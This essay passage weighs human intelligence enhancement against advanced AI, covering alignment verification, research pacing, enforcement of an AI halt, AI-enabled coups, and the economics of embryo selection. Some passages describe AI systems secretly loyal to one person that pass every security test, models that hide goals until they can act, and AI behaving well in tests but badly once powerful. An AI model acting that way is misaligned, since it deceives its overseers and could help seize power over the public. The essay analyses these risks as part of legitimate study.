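But Yudkowsky, quoted in a comment on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, complains that civilisation is "not able to tell whether or not alignment work is real or bogus". AI-written proofs don't have this problem. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify several of the recent ones step by step. A valid proof is just as good if it comes from a hostile AI, so mathematicians don't have to trust the author.

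Nobody can check an alignment proposal this way. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but someone would first have to define mathematically what it means for an AI's aims not to conflict with people's, and accurately describe the AI and the world it acts in, also in mathematical terms. If the description left out something important, the AI could be dangerous even though the proof was valid. Experiments help with weaker systems, but a superintelligence might behave well in every test and badly once it had the power to do as it liked. Yudkowsky and Soares add, in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, that an AI clever enough to solve a problem that has defeated the best human researchers would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

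This is a strong reason not to accept an AI's solution on trust, but enhanced researchers would have no mechanical check either. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such people would know when they were right because they would notice their own rationalisations, but nobody has met a person with that ability. Everyone else would have to take the researchers' word for it. In the discussion of the *Update*, someone called Wei pointed out a similar problem for Yudkowsky: if civilisation can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, policymakers can't tell whether he is right that alignment is so hard.

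AI can still help with the parts of alignment that people can test, such as checking whether a model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being graded. The recent proofs therefore weaken the claim that only smarter people could make progress, but not the claim that someone trustworthy has to judge the result. Without a public way to check the result, whoever judges it will have a great deal of power, whether that is an AI company or a team of enhanced people.

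### Whether cleverer people would build AGI sooner

tsvibt wrote his two posts on enhancement and extinction because several people had asked him whether it would simply produce more clever people to build AGI. He had always taken it for granted that more brainpower was good. To test this, he divides AI research into two kinds, which he labels "Red" and "Blue", and admits that the division is rough.

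Red research uses enormous training runs to scale up methods that already work, while blue research looks for new ideas. At any given moment, red research is more likely to set off an explosion in AI capabilities, but blue research does more to bring AGI closer in the long run. Red research needs large data centres, whose chips, heat and electricity use inspectors can detect. People can do blue research on ordinary computers and by talking to each other, so governments would find it hard to detect or even define.

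Enhancement would most directly help work held back by a shortage of difficult ideas, such as Blue research. Regulation would gain less, partly because nearly all regulators would be unenhanced adults. Red research would also gain less from new ideas, but it could use its money and prestige to recruit enhanced people. Its leaders might also speed up because they fear that enhanced people would overtake or stop them. A government might do the same if a rival had a method of enhancement and refused to share it.

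Alignment research would probably gain less from enhancement than AI research in general. Researchers who try to make AI more capable can run many experiments, soon see what works, and combine a new training method with many existing designs. Many of them can work on separate projects at once. Alignment researchers can't yet study the systems that worry them most, and each newcomer has to understand most of the known obstacles before contributing much. tsvibt concludes that alignment mainly needs more people who are extremely clever, while AI research also benefits from more people who are fairly clever.

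A modest increase in everyone's intelligence would not create an elite, but if tsvibt's argument is right, it would help the AI companies more than it would help alignment. A very large increase for a few people would help alignment more, but it would spread power less.

Speeding up AI research and alignment research equally would not help. Suppose that at today's pace AGI is 30 years away and a solution to alignment is 60 years away. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, AGI would arrive in 15 years and the solution in 30, so AGI would still come first and people would have less time to prepare. In this example, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as AI research for the solution to come first.

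However, enhanced people cannot speed up AI research that finishes before they grow up. If AGI is ten years away, enhancing embryos would be nearly useless, but it would also do almost nothing to speed up AI. Acceleration is a serious worry only if AGI is several decades away, perhaps because governments have stopped its development.

Brain research could speed up AI before it makes anyone smarter. To build implants that load knowledge directly into the brain, scientists would have to decode how people store thoughts and experiences. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that AI researchers might pick up useful ideas from a half-finished version of this work. Shulman made a similar point about brain emulation, saying that understanding pieces of the brain might lead to a new kind of AGI before anyone could copy a whole mind.

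A commenter under *HIA and X-risk part 2* raised a different objection, that strategic competence, meaning good judgement about which problems matter most and what to do about them, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. The commenter based this on how few very intelligent people work on the danger from AI. Ten years ago, the reason could have been that they had never thought about it, but that is no longer plausible. More intelligence might then create harder problems without making anyone better at choosing among them.

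tsvibt's tentative answer was that strategic competence needs both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. For people who have those traits, extra IQ would still help a lot. For people who lack them, intelligence is a poor substitute, though it can make up some of the difference with hard work and good ideas from others.

On that account, enhancement would produce more clever people with good judgement, but also more without it. If only one very intelligent person in a thousand now works on the danger, creating a hundred times as many very intelligent people would leave that proportion unchanged. Having a hundred times as many people working on the danger could still be decisive if solving alignment takes a minimum number of exceptional researchers, but it would help much less if safety depends on a majority of AI researchers agreeing to stop.

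### Stopping AI first

Yudkowsky and Soares accept in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that enhancement is too slow to win a race against AI and is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". Even people much smarter than Einstein probably couldn't design a safe superintelligence in six years while rival companies hurried to build an unsafe one. These people would need years or decades, so governments would have to shut down the AI companies first. Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike enhancement to support the shutdown anyway and argue about human genetics later.

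tsvibt sees enhancement as an answer to the question of what a halt is for. If nobody uses the time to find a lasting solution, the danger returns when the halt ends. He adds that bringing a solution forward by a year is worth as much as making the halt last a year longer. Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could be better at designing treaties and other institutions.

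The halt would have to be very long, though. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). tsvibt's fastest estimate, which assumes the money is available at once, is that the first strongly enhanced children might be born in about 2032, so they would be only about eight in 2040.

A long delay also carries risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. On those figures, delay makes sense if it raises other existential risks by less than one point a year. The risk from asteroids and volcanoes is far below that limit, but the risk from engineered diseases might not be, and an aligned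 superintelligence could help prevent such diseases. His figures are very uncertain, and he wrote before most of the recent progress in AI.

### Who would enforce a halt

Stopping AI for decades would require somebody to have power over everyone who might build it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI, the institute where tsvibt used to work. One of its reasons for a halt is that governments could use AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing, which might lead to extreme concentrations of power. Under the limits in MIRI's *Summary*, training runs above 10²² arithmetic operations would need monitoring, and countries that signed would ban runs above 10²⁴.

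*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce limits on it and restrict research. Countries that broke the rules could face sanctions or the destruction of their infrastructure. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, defending limited military action against a country that refuses to comply, even at the risk of war. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

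Few countries could carry out such a strike, so in practice those few would decide who had broken the rules. Scher mentions the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and offered other countries civilian nuclear energy. It has probably prevented many countries from getting the bomb, but the five states it recognised as nuclear powers in 1970 are still the only ones it recognises. A treaty on AI could similarly favour whichever countries were ahead when it began.

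Supporters of regulation reply that the controls could be fairly ordinary. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, compares rules for AI chips with the American rules for controlled drugs. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, yet a month's supply of the sedative Xanax costs $14. Kokotajlo's team also wants to avoid a single world regulator. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a system in which each country would regulate its own companies and let the others verify this. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new one. The plan's supporters think there is only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like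 it.

Chip controls are less suited to a halt lasting decades, because Blue research could continue without large data centres. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, the plan from Kokotajlo's team, one commenter wanted to limit dangerous research knowledge to vetted people with stable lives and no extreme politics, who would have to sign documents confirming that spreading it was a serious crime. The plan itself requires the ideas to be public. The commenter may be right that secrecy would slow research more, but it would give officials power over what scientists may discuss, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials were abusing that power. Enhancement would increase the pressure for such controls, because smarter people would make faster progress with ordinary computers.

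Fear of this kind of power makes some people reluctant to support a halt. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a coalition that campaigns for an AI treaty, acknowledges that many people would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that turned into an authoritarian dystopia. He thinks a treaty would be good only if it also reduced the concentration of power and wealth. Governments can already restrict access to AI without a treaty. According to the magazine Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models, and the company had to disable the models.

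A halt run by several rival governments would probably concentrate power less than an AGI controlled by one company or state. Each government could refuse to cooperate, and all of them would still depend on human workers and soldiers. Shulman suggested that mind-reading implants might let American and Chinese leaders show each other they were sincere about a treaty. But officials running an emergency authority for 40 years would have time to find reasons to keep it going. If enhancement can arrive in time only with a halt, a fair comparison with AGI has to include the power of whoever enforces the halt.

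### Investors in both technologies

Some of the people who would lose most from a halt have also invested in reproductive genetics. Preventive, a San Francisco company that works on embryo editing, has raised almost $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, 凤凰网 reports. Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, has confirmed that he invested too, according to Fortune (2025). Peter Thiel's Founders Fund backs Nucleus Genomics, which funds germline editing research at Columbia University and hopes to eventually offer editing to its screening customers.

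These investments don't show that anyone sees enhancement as a replacement for AGI. Preventive says it wants to prevent disease, and its founder has said it won't bring an edited baby to term until research shows the technology is safe, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. Preventive's $30 million is also small, between 3 and 15 per cent of what tsvibt thinks strong enhancement would need. Bootstrap Bio, whose founder had written about editing genes for intelligence, closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise more money.

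The overlap makes enhancement less likely to move power away from the people who now control AI. If governments stopped AI development, investors might put some of their money into fertility companies instead. That could bring strong enhancement years closer, but many of the same people would then decide which methods to develop and where to sell them first.

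## Whether those in power would still need other people

An AI company owns its systems and can use them for whatever it likes. But a fertility company only sells a service, and the resulting children can grow up to work for its competitors or vote for politicians who want to close it down. This difference matters because rulers have always needed other people. Even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers, officials and workers on his side, because they can desert, leak documents or go on strike. Advanced AI might be able to do their jobs, which would make rulers less dependent on their support.

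### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how this could happen. It concerns AI far more capable than the AI of 2025, able to surpass the top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and to control robots well enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

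Anyone planning a military coup today has to persuade soldiers to join. That rarely works in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. A commander with robot soldiers wouldn't need to persuade anyone. He also wouldn't have to automate the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other units from intervening.

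AI systems could run surveillance, censor the press and identify political opponents in place of civil servants, who might refuse or tell a journalist. After a coup, AI systems could keep the economy running during a general strike. The new ruler could then replace even the allies who helped him.

Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that European elites in the 19th and 20th centuries shared wealth and power with the rest of the population to prevent riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped their factories. They also had an interest in public schools and healthcare because they needed skilled and healthy workers. If AI and robots did the work, neither reason would hold.

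Even a feudal lord depended on a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith, and owed his peasants protection in return for their labour. Carvalho contrasts him with a rich family that owns a car factory. Today such a family sells cars, pays several kinds of tax and spends the profits on food, cooks and cleaners. If in future it converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and ran its house, it would hardly need to buy or sell anything, and the state would have little to tax.

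In the 80,000 Hours article, Hadshar applies the same reasoning to governments. Happy and healthy people pay more tax and are less likely to rebel, so even a selfish government has a reason to look after them. If AI companies supplied most of its revenue, it would have more reason to look after the companies.

Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome. People can also have political power without being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work and can hardly go on strike, yet democracies spend a great deal on them because they vote. But their votes count only while soldiers and officials accept election results, so replacing them with AI is probably more dangerous than replacing other workers.

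### Loyalty, copying and a growing lead

Automation would concentrate power only if the machines obeyed a few people. A robot soldier that refused illegal orders would restrain a ruler much as an honest officer does. Forethought expects public pressure for such systems, but describes how leaders could get around it. In one scenario, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some staff want ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The AI later carries out legal preparations for a coup. In another scenario, an army that fears a foreign rival rushes to deploy robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

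The head of an AI company could also order its AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems would build the generation after that, and eventually the company might supply the army with robots that passed every security test and then took his side in a coup. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Human spies also hide their loyalties, but someone has to recruit them one at a time, whereas a few corrupted systems can build a whole AI workforce loyal to the same person.

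Once a company has a loyal system, it can run as many copies as its computers allow. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies, if AI matches human experts and needs no more computation than a human brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, while the average American works about 1,800. The copies would do the work of roughly 5 million to 50 billion people, compared with the 20 million or so who now work in research and development worldwide. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Their employers had to persuade them that the work was at least acceptable.

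A lead in AI might also grow by itself. The first project to automate AI research would use each system to develop the next one faster, and competitors who started later might never catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says this process has arguably begun, because AI already does much of the coding in AI development. The paper also reports doubts that a lead would bring lasting dominance, since rivals might steal the technology or find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

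Carvalho describes a slower, commercial version in which a government afraid of falling behind exempts AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, and helps to finance them. The companies can then raise money cheaply and buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and the firms that turn AI into products. Once a customer has dismissed much of its staff and rebuilt its business around AI, the supplier can raise its prices and take most of the profit. If AI companies cut off service to a whole country, they could do as much damage as a national strike.

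For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks from AI over the next five years. The experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe and, even with practical safeguards, gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, as was the worldwide collapse of democracy, so the figure is not the probability of a global dictatorship.

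### Rule that outlasts the ruler

Totalitarian states have usually ended through resistance, a failed succession or war, and loyal AI could prevent all three. If machines did all the economic and military work, the regime's opponents would have no labour to withhold and no force to match the government's, so they might have less power than any oppressed group in history.

Succession is a problem for rulers because their heirs may not share their values. AI systems don't age, so a government run by them could keep applying a dead ruler's values indefinitely. A regime can train human officials in party schools, but it can't keep a copy of them to restore if they change. If an AI system began to behave differently, the regime could compare it with a stored original and replace it.

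War would stop being a threat if one state became much stronger than all the others. Hadshar considers a country or company that keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and grows faster than the rest of the world. For example, if a country started with a quarter of the world's output and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would have 99 per cent after about 25 years. If it grew by 10 per cent a year, that would take almost 90 years, which would give other countries much more time to copy its technology or form an alliance against it.

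Permanent rule might not be brutal. Hadshar points out that rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to torture dissidents or restrict speech. But they would also have no reason to keep their promises, and nobody could correct their mistakes. A ruler's AI could make mistakes too, because it would have to apply his wishes to situations he had never imagined, and after his death nobody could tell it that it had misunderstood him.

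### The same steps with enhanced people

The small gains in intelligence available now would not reduce the number of people a ruler needs, but strong enhancement might. If enhanced engineers were ten times as productive as ordinary ones, a new Manhattan Project might employ 13,000 people instead of 130,000, and a smaller staff is easier to vet, reward and watch. But the remaining 13,000 would be very hard to replace, so each would have more bargaining power. Much of the work of holding on to power, such as guarding buildings and arresting people, also depends more on the number of people than on their intelligence.

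Nobody knows how to write loyalty to a particular person into an embryo's genes. Under present laws, enhanced adults would have the same rights as anyone else. They could resign, sue, vote, speak to the press or join a competitor. A conspirator would have to win them over one by one, and anyone who refused could expose the plot. They might also notice sooner than other people that several innocent-looking orders were parts of a coup. But they might not object. Clever and ambitious officials have served many dictators, and a few thousand enhanced people might agree to take power and share it among themselves.

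In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Millidge suggests that enhanced people could increase their numbers exponentially by spending much of the wealth they create on producing more enhanced children. But each generation would take about 20 years, while a company can put a new AI model into use within hours or days. A competitor who copied the enhancement method a year late would have its own enhanced adults a year late, whereas a year's delay in AI could grow into a much larger gap.

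### What a trillion dollars would buy

Millidge also offers a rough estimate of the cost. He assumes that producing one highly enhanced child would cost $100,000, about as much as IVF and a surrogate mother cost today. He then imagines spending $1 trillion a year, which is about the scale of investment in AI data centres:

$1 trillion / $100,000 = 10 million births a year

That is about as many children as are born in China each year. Millidge warns that the actual cost could be higher, because laboratories would have to make and sequence millions of eggs and sperm, which ordinary IVF does not involve, or lower, because artificial wombs would replace surrogates, who account for most of the present cost. He also leaves out the cost of raising the children. At $10,000 a year for 20 years, that would add $200,000 per child, and $1 trillion would pay for only about 3.3 million children.

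On Millidge's timetable, the first of these children would start work between about 2060 and 2075. By the time the first 10 million turned 20, the funder would have spent $20 trillion but would own none of them. If the funder were an elected government, it would also be creating 10 million new voters a year who could vote it out.

The same money would buy about 10 million powerful AI computers, since a current top model, Nvidia's GB200, also costs roughly $100,000, according to Millidge. Forethought estimates that matching a human brain takes between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. If each computer performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, it could run anything from a tenth of an AI worker to a thousand of them. Ten million computers could then run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, the same range that Forethought gives for an AI company in 2030.

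| | Enhanced children | AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| Number for $1 trillion | 10 million births | 1 million to 10 billion copies |
| Earliest start of work | About 2060 to 2075 | About 2030, if AI matches human experts by then |
| Hours of work a year | About 1,800 | 8,760 |
| Who decides what they work on | They do, within the jobs they accept | The owner |

The range for AI is so wide that nobody can say which workforce would be larger. At the low end, the copies would do the work of 5 million people, fewer than one year's births. The calculation also leaves out electricity and buildings, and the computers would wear out long before a person retired. But the owner could put every copy to work as soon as the computers were running and reassign them all the next morning.

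### The price of obedience

An AI that reliably obeys is less likely to take power for itself but more useful to a person who wants to take power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call this the alignment tradeoff in *Misalignment or misuse?*, which is about AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. Such an AI may disempower everyone if its aims conflict with those of its makers, but if its aims match those of a small group, that group can use it to dominate the rest of humanity. The aims have to match because nobody could carry out a long and complicated plan with an AI that kept pursuing its own aims.

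Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think that aligning AI has to make misuse more likely. An AI is always aligned with somebody, but that could be everyone, if it gave weight to everyone's interests. In practice, however, the techniques that make models helpful and obedient also make them useful for bad purposes. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they can remove the refusals whenever they like with a small amount of further training, and a dictator could force them to do so. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that some influential alignment techniques probably do increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they admit that the question is speculative.

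A statically aligned AI keeps the aims its owner had at the start, while a dynamically aligned AI adjusts its aims as the owner's change. A dynamically aligned AI is less likely to end up in conflict with its owner, but it would also be more useful to a tyrant, because it would help even with plans he hadn't thought of when he acquired it.

People who serve a ruler are rarely loyal in all circumstances. A general who joined the army to defend the constitution may serve a president loyally for years and then refuse to close parliament. Enhanced people would keep that independence, so it would be harder for one person to misuse their abilities than to misuse obedient AI. But for the same reason, nobody could redirect them if their own aims turned out to be bad, which is Millidge's main worry. Enhancement would also create many capable people with their own aims, though they would check one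 another if those aims differed.

The fear of misalignment protects people from some misuse of AI. A would-be dictator has to trust the AI that seizes power for him. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that the dictator could not easily have humans control the AI while it did this, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. Solving alignment would remove this deterrent. This complicates the case for enhancing researchers mainly to solve alignment, which Yudkowsky and Soares support. If those researchers succeeded, superintelligence would be much safer for whoever commanded it, so who commanded it would matter even more.

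Engineers could try to give AI some of the independence that people have. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with coups, that armies buy them from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough of them to take over a country. Commercial pressure works against this independence, since most customers want an assistant that does what they ask. Somebody also has to decide what the law means in difficult cases. If a supreme court announced that it held all the powers of parliament and the government, a human army would probably ignore it, but an army of AI systems that always deferred to the court would obey.

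### Emulations, implants and captive children

Brain emulation would give a ruler human minds with most of the advantages of AI. He could have one devoted officer scanned and run a million copies. If the copies began to have doubts, he could shut them down and restart them from the original scan. The law might give emulations rights, but an operator who ran them in secret could ignore it. Their motives would be easier to understand than an AI's because they came from a human, but that would not spread power.

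Trying to make enhanced people controllable could lead to the same result. Millidge hopes that neuroscience will provide ways to monitor and edit human minds before the first highly enhanced generation grows up. But he points out that very advanced versions of such tools would also make it possible to copy a mind into a computer, and that anyone who fully understood the brain's algorithms could use them to build AGI directly. He concludes that enhancement on this scale makes sense only in a surprisingly narrow range of futures.

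An implant that relied on a company's computers would leave the wearer free to vote and resign, but the company could switch off the extra intelligence. Once the wearer's career depended on the service, the company could raise the price, as Carvalho expects AI suppliers to do with businesses. It could also give worse answers to people it disliked, who would find this hard to prove. A ruler who controlled the company would have power over every customer. Genetic enhancement creates no such dependence, because nobody can withdraw a gene. An implant would create much less dependence if all its software ran inside the wearer's head and other firms could repair the device.

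Children could lose their independence through their upbringing. In Millidge's scenario, lab-made eggs and sperm and artificial wombs separate reproduction from parents, and somebody would have to raise 10 million children a year. If a company or state raised them, it would control their schooling, friendships and much of what they knew about the world. A dictatorship could combine this control with the selection for obedience that Caplan describes.

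Rulers have tried something similar before, with mixed results. The medieval sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as soldiers, called Mamluks, who had no local family to compete for their loyalty. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took over. Ordinary Egyptians gained little power, because the Mamluks ruled as a military caste for more than 250 years. Enhanced people who broke free of their makers might not share power either.

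### How widely people share AI now

At the end of 2026, no single company controls advanced AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and their newest ones score similarly on general tests. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China and are only months behind. More than a billion people use AI.

In January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model called R1, Carvalho considered what would happen if AGI were inexpensive to build and run. Small organisations could run it on their own computers and every country could have its own version, so AI companies could no longer threaten to cut off anyone's access. Hadshar adds that competing companies might keep releasing smarter models to the public, and that AI could make governments more transparent and direct democracy more practical.

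Carvalho doubted that access alone would keep power widely spread. Governments might restrict open models for security reasons. Even if anyone could build a good model, the profits might go to a few large platforms that sold services based on such models, much as Google and Amazon came to dominate the internet without owning its cables. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that open-weight models reduce the concentration of power but give more people the chance to misuse AI.

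Even if everyone had the same models, those with more computing power could run many more copies. A company with ten times as much computing power as another could run ten times as many copies of the same model, and someone with a single computer might run only a few. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

A delay of several months matters more when technology advances faster. Rendall and colleagues quote a prediction that, unless the world agrees to slow down, AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. A country six months behind would then lack five years of progress at the ordinary rate, which could decide a war. If progress stayed closer to its usual pace, the same delay would hardly matter.

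Competition between AI companies would not make rulers need other people again. Carvalho's argument about mutual dependence applies however many companies there are. Twenty rival firms could sell obedient AI soldiers and workers to twenty governments, and the citizens of each country would gain no leverage by withholding their labour, even if they all had an AGI at home. They could use it to organise and to watch their officials, but the government would have far more computers. If citizens instead had strong cognitive enhancement and nobody had AGI, their governments would still have to recruit soldiers from among them.

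## How much advantage enhancement could buy

If governments still had to recruit ordinary people as soldiers and officials, enhanced people could gain power only by being better at the things that bring it. How much better they would be depends on the method. Embryo screening is the only commercially available method intended to raise IQ, and a short formula gives the gain parents can expect.

### Choosing the best of several embryos

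Test makers set the standard deviation of IQ at 15. If a polygenic score explains a share *R*² of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in IQ across a population, the IQs it predicts have a variance of *R*² × 15². About half of this variance is among children of the same parents, because each child receives a random half of each parent's variants. The predicted IQs of one couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of about 15 × √(*R*²/2).

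Parents who implant the top-scoring embryo get the highest of *n* draws from this distribution. If *E*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected gain over an embryo picked at random is:

15 × √(*R*²/2) × *E*(*n*)

For ten embryos, *E*(*n*) is about 1.54. A score that explains 5 per cent of the variance gives a gain of 15 × √0.025 × 1.54, or about 3.7 points. With 10 per cent the gain is 5.2 points, and with 33 per cent it is 9.4. Doubling the share of variance a score explains therefore raises the gain by only about 40 per cent.

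The table gives the expected gain in IQ points for other numbers of embryos. It includes 19 per cent because Nucleus Genomics says its model explains that much. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, takes 33 per cent as the ceiling for the common variants that most scores rely on.

| Variance explained | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 20 embryos | 500 embryos |
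|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 14.0 |
| 33% | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.4 | 18.5 |

Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. Going from 10 to 20 raises the gain by about a fifth, because the second ten will rarely include one much better than the best of the first ten. Most couples have closer to five. Choosing among 500 would require eggs grown in a laboratory, and even that would fall short of strong enhancement. With a score at the 33 per cent ceiling, a gain of 30 points would take more than a million embryos.

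The formula is accurate only if a score predicts as well among siblings as among strangers, and often it doesn't. Researchers build most scores by comparing strangers, so the scores also reflect things that tend to accompany the variants, such as family money or ancestry. Siblings share these, so that part of the prediction is useless for choosing between embryos. The loss is large for schooling. Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15 per cent of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. A company that put the higher figure into the formula would overstate the gain by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

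Losses during IVF reduce the gain further, because the best embryo may not survive freezing, may fail to implant, or may miscarry. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the best genetic score available in 2016 could add about 3 IQ points. Adjusting for the number of eggs and the losses in two groups of IVF patients lowered the estimate to between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

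Losses can be smaller than that. Suppose a couple transfers embryos one at a time, highest score first, and each transfer has a 50 per cent chance of producing a baby. With ten embryos and a score that explains 10 per cent of the variance, the expected gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.8. With five embryos it falls from 3.9 to 2.2, because the couple reaches embryos with middling scores sooner.

### What the companies claim

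Herasight advertises a gain of up to 9 IQ points from embryo selection. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, that figure assumes a couple has twenty embryos, and the company's estimates for five have ranged from 5.3 to 5.9. The post says it probably reflects Herasight's view better than its competitors' views, and its author has used the company's service.

The estimates follow from Herasight's own tests. The company compared 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Within families, each additional standard deviation of its polygenic score was associated with scoring 0.355 standard deviations higher on a reasoning test. The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get different results. After correcting for this noise and including a smaller sample of American children, Herasight got a figure of about 0.45. Putting 0.45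 into the formula in place of √*R*² gives gains of 5.6 points for five embryos, 7.4 for ten and 8.9 for twenty. The uncorrected 0.355 would give 4.4, 5.8 and 7 points.

The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents care about their child's intelligence rather than the result of one short test. But it depends on an estimate of how noisy the test is, and an error in that estimate would also distort the promised gain. When critics objected that the score did worse in the American sample, Herasight replied that the difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for how the tests differ. Outsiders can't fully check these results because Herasight keeps secret how it builds the score. The score is also about a third weaker among African Americans, so they would gain less from the same service.

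Nucleus Genomics projects a 14.3-point gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Without screening, parents would get an average embryo, and the best embryo's expected lead over the average is half that gap. Radar Digital reports that Nucleus puts this lead at 7.2 points. The table gives nearly the same figure for a score that explains 19 per cent of the variance, so Nucleus's arithmetic is sound if its model is as accurate as the company says.

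That is harder to confirm. Nucleus says it evaluated its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, but the family comparisons in *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* (Cordogan, Starr and colleagues, 2025), which Nucleus's founder co-wrote, concern diseases, not IQ. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) mentions an outside analysis that put the lead over an average embryo closer to 5 points, which would mean the score explains about 9 per cent of the variance in IQ. In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify the embryo that would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

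The geneticist Sasha Gusev is a prominent critic of using DNA to predict IQ. He dismissed IQ tests based on adults' DNA in *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, then turned to embryos in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Using a large study of siblings, he estimated that a score built from common variants could explain at most 14 per cent of the variation in IQ within families. He simulated 100,000 families choosing among ten embryos and found a gain of about 6 IQ points with a score at that ceiling, and about 3.5 with the best score then published. By comparison, he notes, one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. He writes that comparisons between the best and worst embryos have "no correspondence to a real world action".

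Gusev wrote before Herasight published its results, and he doubted that better algorithms would help much. Herasight's score improves on the ones he knew and now seems to be close to his ceiling. For ten embryos, his ceiling is 6 points and Herasight's uncorrected figure is 5.8, and correcting for noise would raise both. So he and the companies disagree less about the numbers than about whether they are impressive. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* gives a much higher ceiling, but that estimate comes from studies of unrelated people, in which family background can inflate the result.

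A couple choosing among five embryos could expect a gain of about 3 IQ points if the genetic score they used explained 19 per cent of the variance in IQ and each transfer had an even chance of leading to a birth. This figure is a projection from data on adults, because nobody has tested the IQs of children whose parents chose them this way.

Ordinary schooling can raise IQ by as much. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised IQ by between 1 and 5 points. So rich families can already buy their children an advantage of this size, and governments already provide gains this large to whole populations.

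### Selecting again and again

Repeated selection could raise IQ far more than a single choice. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimates that a single choice of the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, the best of 100 would add 18.8, and the best of 1,000 would add 24.3. These estimates assume that predicted IQs among a couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, as they would if the genetic score used to predict IQ explained half its variance.

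Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeated embryo selection using lab-made eggs and sperm, choosing one embryo in ten each round, would add less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Each round starts from a higher average than the last and reshuffles the genetic variants, which creates combinations that a single batch would almost never contain.

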